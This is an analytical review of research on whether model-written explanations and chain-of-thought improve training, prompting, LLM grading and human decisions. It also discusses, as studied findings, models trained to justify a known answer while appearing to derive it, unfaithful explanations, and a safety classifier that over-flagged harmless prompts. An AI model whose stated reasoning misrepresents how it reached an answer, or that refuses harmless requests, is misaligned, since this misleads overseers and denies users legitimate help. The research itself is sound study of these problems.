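In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict from medical histories whether a person would develop dementia within five years. Another model wrote the training explanations after seeing the correct outcome. The researchers measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who develops dementia than to one who doesn't (0.5 for random guessing).

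Over 504 combinations of settings, the average was 0.734 for models trained on labels alone. It was only 0.604 for models that wrote a free-form explanation first and 0.592 for those that explained in steps. Better explanations would probably not have helped, since a clinical expert rated a sample as accurate and true to the patients' records. In a further experiment, the researchers moved the same text to after the label:

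| Model | Labels only | Explanation first | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

This removed the harm but may not have brought a real benefit, because the test set had only 853 people, and on another measure Qwen3 did slightly worse with explanations than without.

Su and colleagues suggest two reasons why writing the explanation before the label is harmful. First, the training explanations were written with knowledge of the outcome, so the model can learn to rely on them when predicting the label. In use, it has to rely on explanations it generates before the outcome is known. Second, a good explanation may not identify what distinguishes one patient from another. One training explanation for a man who developed dementia cites alcohol problems, epilepsy and cerebrovascular disease. People who never develop dementia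 can have the same conditions, so a sensible explanation of the right answer can still be a poor basis for prediction.

Putting the explanation second is not always enough to prevent harm. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models on Chinese tasks such as classifying topics and detecting a writer's stance. They averaged the results over five tasks:

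| Training | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Explanation, then label | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Label, then explanation | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Separate tasks, separate losses | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Shi and colleagues blame the usual practice of averaging the loss over all tokens. If a label is one token and its explanation 99, the label is only 1% of the tokens, and the model may learn it poorly. In their remedy, which resembles the method of Hsieh and colleagues, the model learns labels and explanations as separate tasks, and the loss is the average over label tokens plus the average over explanation tokens. This was the only method that beat training on labels alone at every size. Camburu and colleagues had used the weight α in their joint loss for a similar purpose.

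A diluted label can't be the only reason, because labels were also a small part of the text in Alderete and colleagues' experiment, where explanations helped. The length of the explanations and the type of task may matter too. The benefit for larger models was under half a point. Explanations helped more on tasks a model had not trained on, but again mainly for small models. On an unseen reading task, they raised the smallest model's accuracy from 28.2% to 39.4% and the 7B model's from 80.8% to 81.4%.

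Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, went to the other extreme and removed the answer from the loss altogether. They trained ten open-weight models only to justify answers they had already been given:

L = −Σ log p(eₜ | x, y, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

In Sin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose in 91% of combinations of model and test, compared with the original models answering directly. This loss does not reward right answers, so any gain from the training must come through the shared weights. The average relative improvement on AMC mathematics contests was 44%. Most of the models had solved fewer than a fifth of these problems, so for them a 44% gain would be less than nine percentage points. Instructing the models to justify their answers, without any training, also helped, but the trained models did better in 73% of cases. Sin and colleagues also cite two studies of vision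 tasks in which answer-first training did worse than training without reasoning.

Whether a student model benefits from training on a larger teacher model's reasoning depends partly on what the student can already do. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found that earlier studies had compared students taught by different teachers without checking how accurate the students were before training. When they checked this for Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, most students had become less accurate after training. They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers scored on average at least 30 points higher than students. Training helped consistently on 10 or 11 of these tasks, depending on the teachers. Recent models have already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so a teacher's explanations may add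 little and disrupt what they know.

Stopping training too early can also hide a benefit. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that models trained on long reasoning first get worse at other kinds of task, then improve beyond their starting point. It also reports that stronger models learn procedures they can use on other tasks, while weaker ones mostly imitate the length of the text.

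### Reasoning towards a known answer

In most of these experiments, the author of the explanation knew the correct answer. STaR, short for "self-taught reasoner", has a model write such explanations for itself. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and it works in rounds:

1. The model reasons about each training question and gives an answer.
2. The developers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers.
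3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The developers remove the hints and train the model on all the reasoning that ends in a correct answer. The improved model then starts the next round.

The method needs only correct answers and a few examples of reasoning, and it raised accuracy on common-sense questions. But step 3 is a problem for faithfulness, because the model writes its reasoning to fit an answer it has been given. The developers then remove the hint and train the model on the text as if the reasoning had led to the answer. The model therefore practises justifying a known answer while appearing to derive it. In step 2, a bad argument can also stay in the training data if the model guessed the right answer.

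In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's accuracy changes when it is trained on reasoning it wrote after seeing the answer. Qwen3 8B wrote reasoning for 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once after being shown the answer and told to reason towards it. The researchers kept only the reasoning that reached the correct answer and trained one copy of the model on each set.

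| Test | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Before training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on reasoning written without the answer therefore did not improve its score, and training on reasoning written to reach a given answer lowered it a lot, even though every training example was correct.

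Showing the model the answer did little harm by itself. When the researchers showed it the answer but told it to derive the result first, accuracy on MATH-500 was 90.7%, and with more neutral instructions it was about 94%. The main problem was asking the model to argue for the answer. Reasoning written in response often stated the answer near the beginning. Lee and colleagues took those examples and deleted only the line where the answer first appeared. A model trained on the originals scored 64.2%, and one trained on the edited versions scored 88.8%.

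They found no such drop in accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. This may be why STaR could improve accuracy on common-sense questions, where a model chooses an option rather than deriving a result. But accuracy on mathematics was still 4.0 points lower when they followed STaR more closely and showed the answer only for problems the model had failed.

The trained models also learned this pattern. On MATH-500, where no model was given the answer, the model trained on answer-driven reasoning stated its own answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other model. This suggests that it more often chose an answer first and then justified it. To confirm this, researchers would have to alter the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did.

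*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that telling a model to ignore the answer it had seen strengthened the answer's influence on its reasoning. Having the model first plan the structure of its reasoning worked better.

Training a model on reasoning can also make its answers depend more on its own reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) scores how much a model's answer causally depends on its reasoning. When developers used only reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, the score fell from about 0.1 to 0.05. When they first trained the model on 64 or more examples of expert reasoning, the score ended at about 0.4. A model may learn to use its reasoning from expert steps that lead to the answer, but learn to ignore it from steps written after the answer was known.

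Developers can't tell from an increase in accuracy which of these has happened, and accuracy can increase without training on correct reasoning. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), training on model-written reasoning that always ended in a wrong answer could still improve models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and it often helped more than correct reasoning written by people. The paper's explanation is that model-written text is closer to what the model being trained would write, and so easier to learn from. Many of the individual reasoning steps may also have been sound.

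### Misleading cues

Training on explanations might be more useful for teaching a model to ignore shortcuts than for raising its ordinary accuracy. A model trained only on SNLI's labels can rely on single words such as "sleeping" to predict the label. Writing the explanation as well requires the model to represent how the two sentences in each example are related.

Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for Explanations Improves Adversarial NLI*, found that on sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts, models that gave a label and an explanation did better than models that gave only a label. Single words that had strongly predicted the right label became uninformative when the model also had to explain.

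In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on data in which they had made an irrelevant feature correlate with the label, then tested it on data without that feature. Training the model to explain its answers reduced the resulting loss of accuracy by 15.4 points on e-SNLI, but by only 1.2 on ComVE. Explanations written by a model also worked well.

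Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) got less encouraging results with shortcuts already in existing datasets. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, learning to explain could make models more robust when they had few training examples, but tended to make them less robust when they had many. The effect also varied with model type, model size and the content of the explanations. With many examples, a model may learn to use the shortcut for its labels and a separate process for its explanations, since training doesn't require the two to be connected.

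Alderete and colleagues' safety classifier provides newer evidence. When trained only on labels, it flagged 66.0% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, apparently because it had learned to react to alarming words. When trained with reasons, it flagged 29.1% of them and caught more of the truly harmful prompts. This improvement is much larger than the 4.0 points on ordinary test prompts. Training with mismatched reasons also reduced the false alarms, to between 40% and 45%, so much of the improvement did not depend on giving the model the right reason for each prompt.

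## Whether explanations in the prompt or the output make answers more accurate

Unlike training, prompting does not change a model's weights. It can change an answer only through the text before that answer, which includes the prompt and anything the model has already written.

Let x be the question and c the rest of the prompt, such as instructions and solved examples. A model that answers first draws its answer y from p(y | c, x), whatever explanation e it writes afterwards. If the explanation comes first, the probability of an answer is an average over all the explanations the model might write:

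p(y | c, x) = Σ p(e | c, x) · p(y | c, x, e)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it answers directly. When it explains first, its reasoning is sound for 70% of questions, and it gets 90% of those right but only 20% of the rest. Its accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. If its reasoning were sound only half the time, its accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%, which is worse than answering directly. If it answers before explaining, its accuracy is 60% regardless of the quality of the explanation.

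That 60% can still change if the prompt changes. A request for an explanation and any explanations in the solved examples are both part of c, and both come before the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking for an explanation lowered accuracy, and another in which adding "Please answer this question" also lowered it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of explanations in the prompt from the effect of explanations in the output. Large models did much better at school mathematics when the solved examples in the prompt gave reasoning before the answer. When the reasoning came after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. The examples contained the same information in both cases, so the gain must have come from the reasoning the model wrote before answering.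 The small models that Wadhwa and colleagues trained did benefit from reasoning after the answer, but training had changed their weights, which prompting does not do.

### Using explanations to check answers

Mathematics suits this method because each step produces a number that the next step needs. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested it on three sets of questions about short texts. In the synthetic set, a text might state, among other facts, that Mary hangs out with Danielle and that Danielle is a student, and the question is who hangs out with a student. The other two sets were AdvHotpot, which has harder questions about several paragraphs, some of them misleading, and e-SNLI. The table shows accuracy for two OpenAI models of the time, with explanations in different places in the solved examples and the output.

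| Model | Explanation | Synthetic | AdvHotpot | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | None | 54.8% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| InstructGPT | Before the answer | 58.5% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| InstructGPT | After the answer | 53.6% | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | None | 72.0% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | Before the answer | 86.9% | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | After the answer | 81.1% | 77.2% | 69.4% |

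Explaining before answering improved the stronger model's accuracy on all three datasets but lowered InstructGPT's accuracy on e-SNLI by 15 points. It also lowered the accuracy of two older models, GPT-3 and OPT, on e-SNLI and the synthetic questions. These results fit the worked example, in which explaining first improves accuracy only if the reasoning is usually sound.

On the synthetic questions, text-davinci-002 gained nine points in accuracy even when it explained after answering. Those explanations came too late to affect its answers, so the gain must have come from the explanations in the prompt's solved examples, perhaps because they showed that each answer depends on two facts. Explanations in a prompt can therefore improve accuracy in a way that Wei and colleagues' mathematics test did not detect.

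When InstructGPT answered the synthetic questions and then explained its answers, 95.2% of the explanations supported the answer, but only 51.6% stated facts that were in the text. The false explanations were still useful because they usually accompanied wrong answers. In 89.6% of cases, the explanation and the answer were either both correct or both wrong.

Ye and Durrett used this to correct the model. They went through its five most probable answers in order and chose the first whose explanation contained only sentences from the text. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. An explanation that comes after an answer can therefore improve the final result if something outside the model checks the explanation and can reject the answer. This can work even if the explanation is unfaithful, as long as false explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

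Few tasks allow such an exact check. For e-SNLI, the researchers used the share of an explanation's words that also appeared in the premise as a rough substitute. They used 128 labeled examples to learn to adjust the model's probabilities based on this score, which raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. Adjusting the probabilities without the explanations gave 65.4%, so the explanations contributed about three points.

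### Two meanings of "post hoc"

Papers use "post hoc" to mean two different things: that an explanation's author already knew the answer, or that the explanation comes after the answer in the text. The workers on e-SNLI knew each label before they explained it, but a developer can put their explanations before the labels in a prompt. A model that follows this pattern will write its own explanation before it answers, so its answer can depend on that explanation.

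Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, did something similar with a method called AMPLIFY, which makes the explanations automatically:

1. Fine-tune a small model, GPT-2, on the task.
2. Find questions that the large model gets wrong, and choose those on which the small model is most confidently wrong.
3. Use gradients to find the five words in each question that most favour the correct answer in the small model.
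4. Put these words into a fixed sentence, which says that they are important clues to the correct answer, and place it between the question and the answer.

The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy with solved examples that contained only answers, human-written chains of thought or AMPLIFY's sentences.

| Task | Answers only | Chain of thought | AMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks (finding the sarcastic sentence) | 75.0% | 69.4% | 91.6% |
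| Causal Judgment | 57.8% | 63.1% | 76.3% |
| Ruin Names (finding a funny change to a name) | 69.6% | 62.9% | 77.5% |
| Formal Fallacies | 51.4% | 54.6% | 59.9% |
| Finding translation errors | 43.2% | 54.7% | 60.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 75.2% | 77.9% |

These explanations do not describe any model's decision, because GPT-3.5 did not help choose the words and GPT-2 had not given the answer the words supported. GPT-3.5 may still learn from the explanations which parts of a question to attend to.

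The table doesn't show how much they contributed, though. AMPLIFY also drew on a model trained for the task, and it chose its examples from the large model's mistakes, while the other two prompts followed earlier work. Some of the tests were probably small as well. Every Snarks score, including those for GPT-3, is a percentage that is possible with 36 questions. If there were 36, AMPLIFY got 33 right, compared with 27 for the prompt with answers alone.

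In self-AMPLIFY, Bhan and colleagues (2024) had the language model explain its own answers instead of using a separate small model. After answering, the model either identifies the important words or writes a step-by-step explanation, which is then added to the solved examples (described in Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*). Bhan and colleagues tested the method only on small language models and did not assess the quality of the explanations.

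### Who should write the explanations

Dhaini and colleagues then compared three sources of explanation on six tasks. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and each prompt contained six solved examples that the model had got wrong without help. The explanations in these examples came from people, from the model under test or from another model (GPT-4o mini or OpenAI's o3-mini). The people and models had the correct answers when they wrote the explanations. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models. "Step by step" means that the prompt contained no examples but asked the model to reason before answering.

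| Task | Question only | Step by step | Six examples, no explanations | Own explanations | Human | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.0% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| e-SNLI | 59.3% | 59.1% | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Snarks | 56.6% | 75.2% | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Boolean (evaluating true/false expressions) | 51.6% | 80.6% | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% |
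| Causal Judgment | 58.7% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| GSM8K | 24.6% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% |

The researchers conclude that explanations often improve accuracy on the first five tasks, especially when they come from another model or from people. GPT-4o mini's explanations raised average accuracy across all six tasks from 68.6% to 77.0%, but nearly nine tenths of this gain came from two of the first five, Snarks and Boolean. On ECQA and e-SNLI, no source's explanations raised accuracy by more than a percentage point over the same number of examples without explanations.

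Some explanations also caused large drops in accuracy that the averages don't show. Llama 70B's accuracy on e-SNLI was 43.5% with o3-mini's explanations, compared with 73.5% without explanations and 80.7% with human ones. The researchers had told the models writing the e-SNLI explanations not to hint at the label, which might have made it harder for Llama 70B to learn how the reasons led to the label. However, GPT-4o mini had the same instruction, and its explanations barely changed Llama 70B's accuracy.

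The models' own explanations were the least useful overall, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The printed instruction for this condition asked the model to answer and then explain its answer in three steps, while the solved examples put the explanation first. The other conditions used a different instruction. If some models followed the instruction and others followed the examples, only those that followed the examples could have used their explanations to reach an answer, which matters a lot in mathematics.

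The GSM8K baseline is also odd because six examples without explanations raised accuracy from 24.6% to 72.4%, a much larger gain than final answers alone should produce. The models were probably writing out their calculations in this condition too. GSM8K includes a worked solution with every answer, so the examples may have contained these solutions.

### Whether faithful explanations are more useful

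Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanations help more if they are more faithful. They scored the explanations in two ways:

- LExT is the average of three scores. These measure whether an explanation can answer questions derived from it, whether rewriting it to support another answer changes the model's answer, and whether the model notices that information is missing when its key words are removed.
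- The edit test changes as little of the explanation as possible to make it support another answer. If the model then gives that answer in a new session, the original explanation counts as faithful.

They then filled the prompts with the explanations that scored highest or lowest. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with explanations chosen at random. The first row averages their results for the five tasks other than GSM8K.

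| Tasks | Most faithful (LExT) | Most faithful (edit test) | Least faithful (LExT) | Least faithful (edit test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks | −0.3 | +1.1 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| GSM8K | +7.3 | −0.3 | −4.8 | −38.3 |
| All six | +1.0 | +0.9 | −3.5 | −4.1 |

The detailed results give much weaker support than the bottom row, which suggests that faithful explanations help a little and unfaithful ones do some harm. When faithfulness is measured by the edit test, the least faithful explanations helped more than the most faithful ones on the five tasks outside mathematics. When it is measured by LExT, the small average gain from faithful explanations would be a slight loss without one result, a 35-point rise in Llama 70B's accuracy on GSM8K. About two thirds of the harm from explanations with low LExT scores comes from Llama 8B on ECQA, where accuracy fell from 78% to 23%, close to guessing among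 five options. Changes this large might occur if some sets of examples affected whether or how the model wrote its reasoning, but the researchers did not test this.

Choosing different explanations also meant choosing different questions for the prompt. Dhaini and colleagues ran the same examples without their explanations, so the two effects can be separated. Across the five tasks, explanations raised accuracy from 67.9% to 70.9% with randomly chosen examples, but only from 70.2% to 70.6% with the examples that had the highest LExT scores. The high-scoring examples had more helpful questions than the random ones, but their supposedly faithful explanations added almost nothing.

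The two measures gave opposite results for 50.4% of explanations, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. LExT's cutoff was supposed to label only the top quarter of explanations as faithful, but at least 158 of 250 passed it for Mistral on GSM8K, so many scores must have been tied.

Both measures mostly test whether a model follows an explanation in its input, rather than whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. The model had originally got every example in these prompts wrong, and the researchers then had it write a new explanation for the correct answer, so the new explanation cannot report the original decision. With randomly chosen examples, average accuracy on the five tasks was 4.7 points lower when the researchers instead kept the models' explanations for their wrong answers.

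So we can't tell from these results whether true faithfulness improves accuracy, but there is little reason to expect it to. A faithful explanation of a mistake describes bad reasoning, which helps someone debugging the model but is a poor example for the model to imitate. An argument for the right answer is a better example, even if it came from another model and so can't be a report of the first model's decision. An explanation that improves accuracy in a prompt isn't necessarily faithful, and developers are unlikely to improve accuracy much by selecting for faithfulness.

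### Explanations attached to the wrong example

The wording of an explanation may help even if its reasons are irrelevant. To test this, Dhaini and colleagues kept the examples with the highest LExT scores but shuffled the explanations between questions from the same task. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini's explanations on the four tasks with the clearest differences. The last column is the accuracy with the right explanations minus the drop they report.

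| Task | No explanations | Right explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4% | 77.0% | 64.6% |
| e-SNLI | 73.7% | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Snarks | 61.4% | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Boolean | 73.2% | 92.6% | 74.5% |

On Snarks, the models kept most of the gain even when the explanations were about the wrong sentences. The prompt may have helped mainly by getting them to discuss the sentences before choosing. On Boolean, where an explanation evaluates a particular expression, the gain almost disappeared. On ECQA and e-SNLI, shuffled explanations led to much lower accuracy than no explanations. Alderete and colleagues found that reasons for the wrong prompt still helped in training, so a model may be able to ignore mismatched explanations when it trains on thousands of examples, even though they mislead it when it sees only six.

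Explanations from a different task also lowered accuracy, by 7.5 points on average. On ECQA and e-SNLI, they lowered it less than shuffled explanations from the same task did, perhaps because a model can more easily ignore an explanation that is obviously about something else.

### Explaining the model's mistakes

Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, gave models general advice drawn from explanations of their mistakes, instead of solved examples that explain why particular answers are right. They grouped a model's mistakes on training questions by similarity, using its internal values, and took a typical mistake from each group. A person explained each mistake and revised the explanation until adding it to the wrong response led the model to the right answer. GPT-4o mini condensed these explanations, between 4 and 11 for each model and task, into several possible summaries.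 The researchers chose the summary whose effect on the model's internal values was most like that of the full explanations, and put it before every new question, which added 162 tokens on average.

Across 11 Gemma and Qwen models, FLEx raised average accuracy over step-by-step reasoning by 8.7 points on CounterBench, a set of yes/no questions about hypothetical changes, and by 1.5 points on GSM8K. Sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer raised GSM8K accuracy more, by 3.6 points. The paper's headline figure, that FLEx removes up to 83% of remaining errors, comes from a third benchmark that measures whether the reasoning follows instructions about its form. On the two benchmarks that score answers, the largest reduction in errors was 54%.

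Some of the gain may come from better formatting. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy on CounterBench rose from 21.3% to 42.6%, but guessing yes or no would score about 50%. The model must often have failed to answer in the required format, which the researchers count as an error.

Unchecked explanations written by GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on CounterBench and 8.3 points on GSM8K. Summaries of correct solutions that didn't explain the mistake raised accuracy by 0.3 points on CounterBench and lowered it by 2.1 points on GSM8K. Avsian and colleagues conclude that checking the explanations is essential. But the unchecked explanations were also written by a model rather than a person, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of checking.

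Advice based on one model's mistakes could help another. Qwen 7B gained 8.1 points on CounterBench from advice about its own mistakes, and between 0.9 and 6.7 points from advice written for nine of the other ten models. The explanations apparently helped because the models made similar mistakes. The researchers kept an explanation if it corrected the model's answer, whether or not it identified what had gone wrong inside the model.

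### Tasks on which reasoning helps

The results from Dhaini and colleagues also suggest when reasoning before the answer helps. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, rather than asking only the question, raised accuracy by 56 points on GSM8K, 29 on Boolean and 19 on Snarks, but by only 6 on Causal Judgment. It made almost no difference on ECQA or e-SNLI. Mathematics problems and logical expressions have intermediate results that a model can write down and use. Common-sense questions often have none, so the answer depends on whether the model has the relevant association.

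In 2022, Ye and Durrett gave a similar reason for their small gains. They noted that the largest benefits in earlier work came from tasks resembling computer programs, such as adding whole numbers. The Snarks task is a partial exception. Human-written chains of thought lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on it in 2023, but step-by-step reasoning helped in 2026. Lanham and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on whether the model can already do the task without writing out any reasoning first.

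Reasoning models change what these comparisons measure, because they reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks them to. A request for "only the answer" shortens the visible reply, but the answer still follows the model's reasoning. Putting the answer before the explanation should therefore reduce accuracy less than it did for older models. Explanations in the prompt could still help by providing information the model lacks, but the model no longer needs them in order to work in steps. None of the four models Dhaini and colleagues tested is a reasoning model, so the gains they found may not carry over to reasoning models.

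### When a model grades text

Developers often have a language model grade other models' outputs and give reasons with each score. The order of the reasons and the score matters here too, because a score that comes after the reasons may depend on them too much.

Early findings conflicted on whether models grade text better when they give reasons before a score. *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023) reports that ChatGPT graded slightly worse when it gave its reasons first. The reasons were mostly negative, and the scores depended more on them than on the text, so good and bad texts received similar scores. *BatchEval* (2024), citing a 2023 paper by Chiang and Lee, states that analysing before scoring typically works better. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), changing the order of the reasons and the score shifted some models' scores even when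 their reasons were similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models generally became less consistent when they gave a verdict without explaining it first, though consistency does not guarantee accuracy.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a grading model decide whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met a given criterion. They compared having the model write a critique before its verdict, after it, and not at all. They then used the verdicts as rewards to train other models.

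Graders that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best trained models in 12 of 16 settings, counting ties. With a small grader, Qwen2.5 3B, one model scored 0.302 on a science test when the critique came first, 0.340 with no critique and 0.346 when the critique came second. Most of the improvement from 0.302 to 0.346 therefore came from not having a critique before the verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader writes inaccurate critiques and then follows them. The remaining 0.006 must come from the changed prompt or from chance, because a critique written after the verdict cannot affect it.

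When the grader was gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, no order was clearly best, and most differences were under one point. One would expect this if the model had already reasoned before writing either the critique or the verdict.

Verdicts were most accurate when the critique came second in five of eight settings. But three stronger models determined the correct verdicts by majority vote, so accuracy means agreement with those models rather than with people. Graders also accepted more answers when the critique came second, so they rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more incorrect ones.

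*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when GPT-4 rated a text's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output, its earlier ratings biased the later ones. The later ratings also agreed less well with experts' ratings.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes that a grader first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then assign scores from these notes alone. The grader cannot edit the notes afterwards, so it cannot change its evidence to suit a score it has already given. However, a model that leans towards one answer from the start could still choose quotations that favour that answer.

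## Whether explanations make people's decisions more accurate

Often a model only advises, and a person makes the final decision. An explanation could then improve accuracy without changing the model's answer, by helping the person decide when to accept it. To find out whether it does, researchers need to measure the accuracy of:

- the person alone
- the model alone
- the person with the model's answer
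- the person with the model's answer and an explanation

The effect of an explanation is the difference in accuracy between people who see only the model's answer and people who see both the answer and the explanation. A study that lacks the answer-only group may credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the answer. The model's own accuracy also matters, because a person who is less accurate than the model, even with its help, would do better to accept every answer. Researchers use the term "complementary performance" for cases where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone.

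In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. They found none in which people helped by a model were more accurate than both the people alone and the model alone. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Because the model was so much more accurate than the people, any explanation that made them trust it more would have looked like a success, regardless of its content.

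### Accepting more answers, right and wrong

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer, with or without an explanation, and accepts or rejects it:

| What the person sees | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the model | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 68 | 10 | 78% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 72 | 14 | 86% | 78% |

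The explanations persuade the person to accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones, so accuracy stays the same. More generally, let p be the model's accuracy, and suppose explanations raise the acceptance rate by a for right answers and by b for wrong ones. On yes/no questions, the change in the person's accuracy is:

p · a − (1 − p) · b

In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same explanations would raise accuracy by 3.75 points. If it were right 60% of the time, they would lower accuracy by 5 points. An overall result can therefore depend as much on the model's accuracy as on the quality of the explanations, so reporting results separately for the model's right and wrong answers is more informative.

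### Experiments from before language models wrote the explanations

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 online workers make predictions about people from short descriptions. Half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and half whether someone had a high income. In each half, 50 workers had no help, 50 saw a model's answer and 50 saw the answer with an explanation. The explanation was a rule listing features that were enough to produce the model's answer, whatever the person's other features were.

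When predicting income, workers who saw the model's answer were more accurate than those without help. The model was right about 84% of the time on this task. Adding the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.28). When workers predicted reoffending, where the model was right about 69% of the time, neither the answer nor the explanation helped significantly. Workers accepted the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones, but explanations did not increase this difference. Only 14 of the 200 workers who had the model's help were more accurate than the model, and ten of them had seen no explanations.

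The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. In *Natural-XAI*, a tutorial on written explanations, Camburu and Akata also note that the study used feature-based explanations, and they call for a replication with written ones.

Bansal and colleagues used written explanations in one of their three tasks. They chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers randomly assigned about 100 workers to each condition. All workers who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

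For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT, the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanation of the correct option and wrote similar arguments for the other options. These arguments served only to justify an option, so when the model was wrong, workers could read a competent argument for its wrong answer.

On all three tasks, workers who saw the model's answer and confidence were more accurate than either the model or people alone. On beer reviews, for example, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations of the model's answer made no significant difference on any of the tasks, and workers who saw them on beer reviews were right 88% of the time.

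As in the worked example, this average combines opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer improved decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly alone, so workers may have noticed the model's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. They found out after each question whether they had been right, which made this easier than it would be for a judge who has to wait years to learn whether a defendant reoffends.

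The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers when the model was unsure. Workers then agreed with the model less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A person who doubts the model's answer must still find the right one. On the LSAT, 63% of workers who saw these explanations called the model's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. People's opinions of explanations are therefore a poor guide to whether explanations improve their decisions.

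### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose someone asks a model whether there is a way through a maze, and the model outputs "yes". Without an explanation, they must either trust the model or solve the maze themselves. If the model also draws a path, they can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path themselves.

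If a person can always tell whether the model is right, and works out the answer alone when it is wrong, their accuracy is:

m + (1 − m) · h

Here m is the model's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the remaining questions. If both are 70%, the person reaches 91% accuracy. In an example from Fok and Weld, even a model that was right 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

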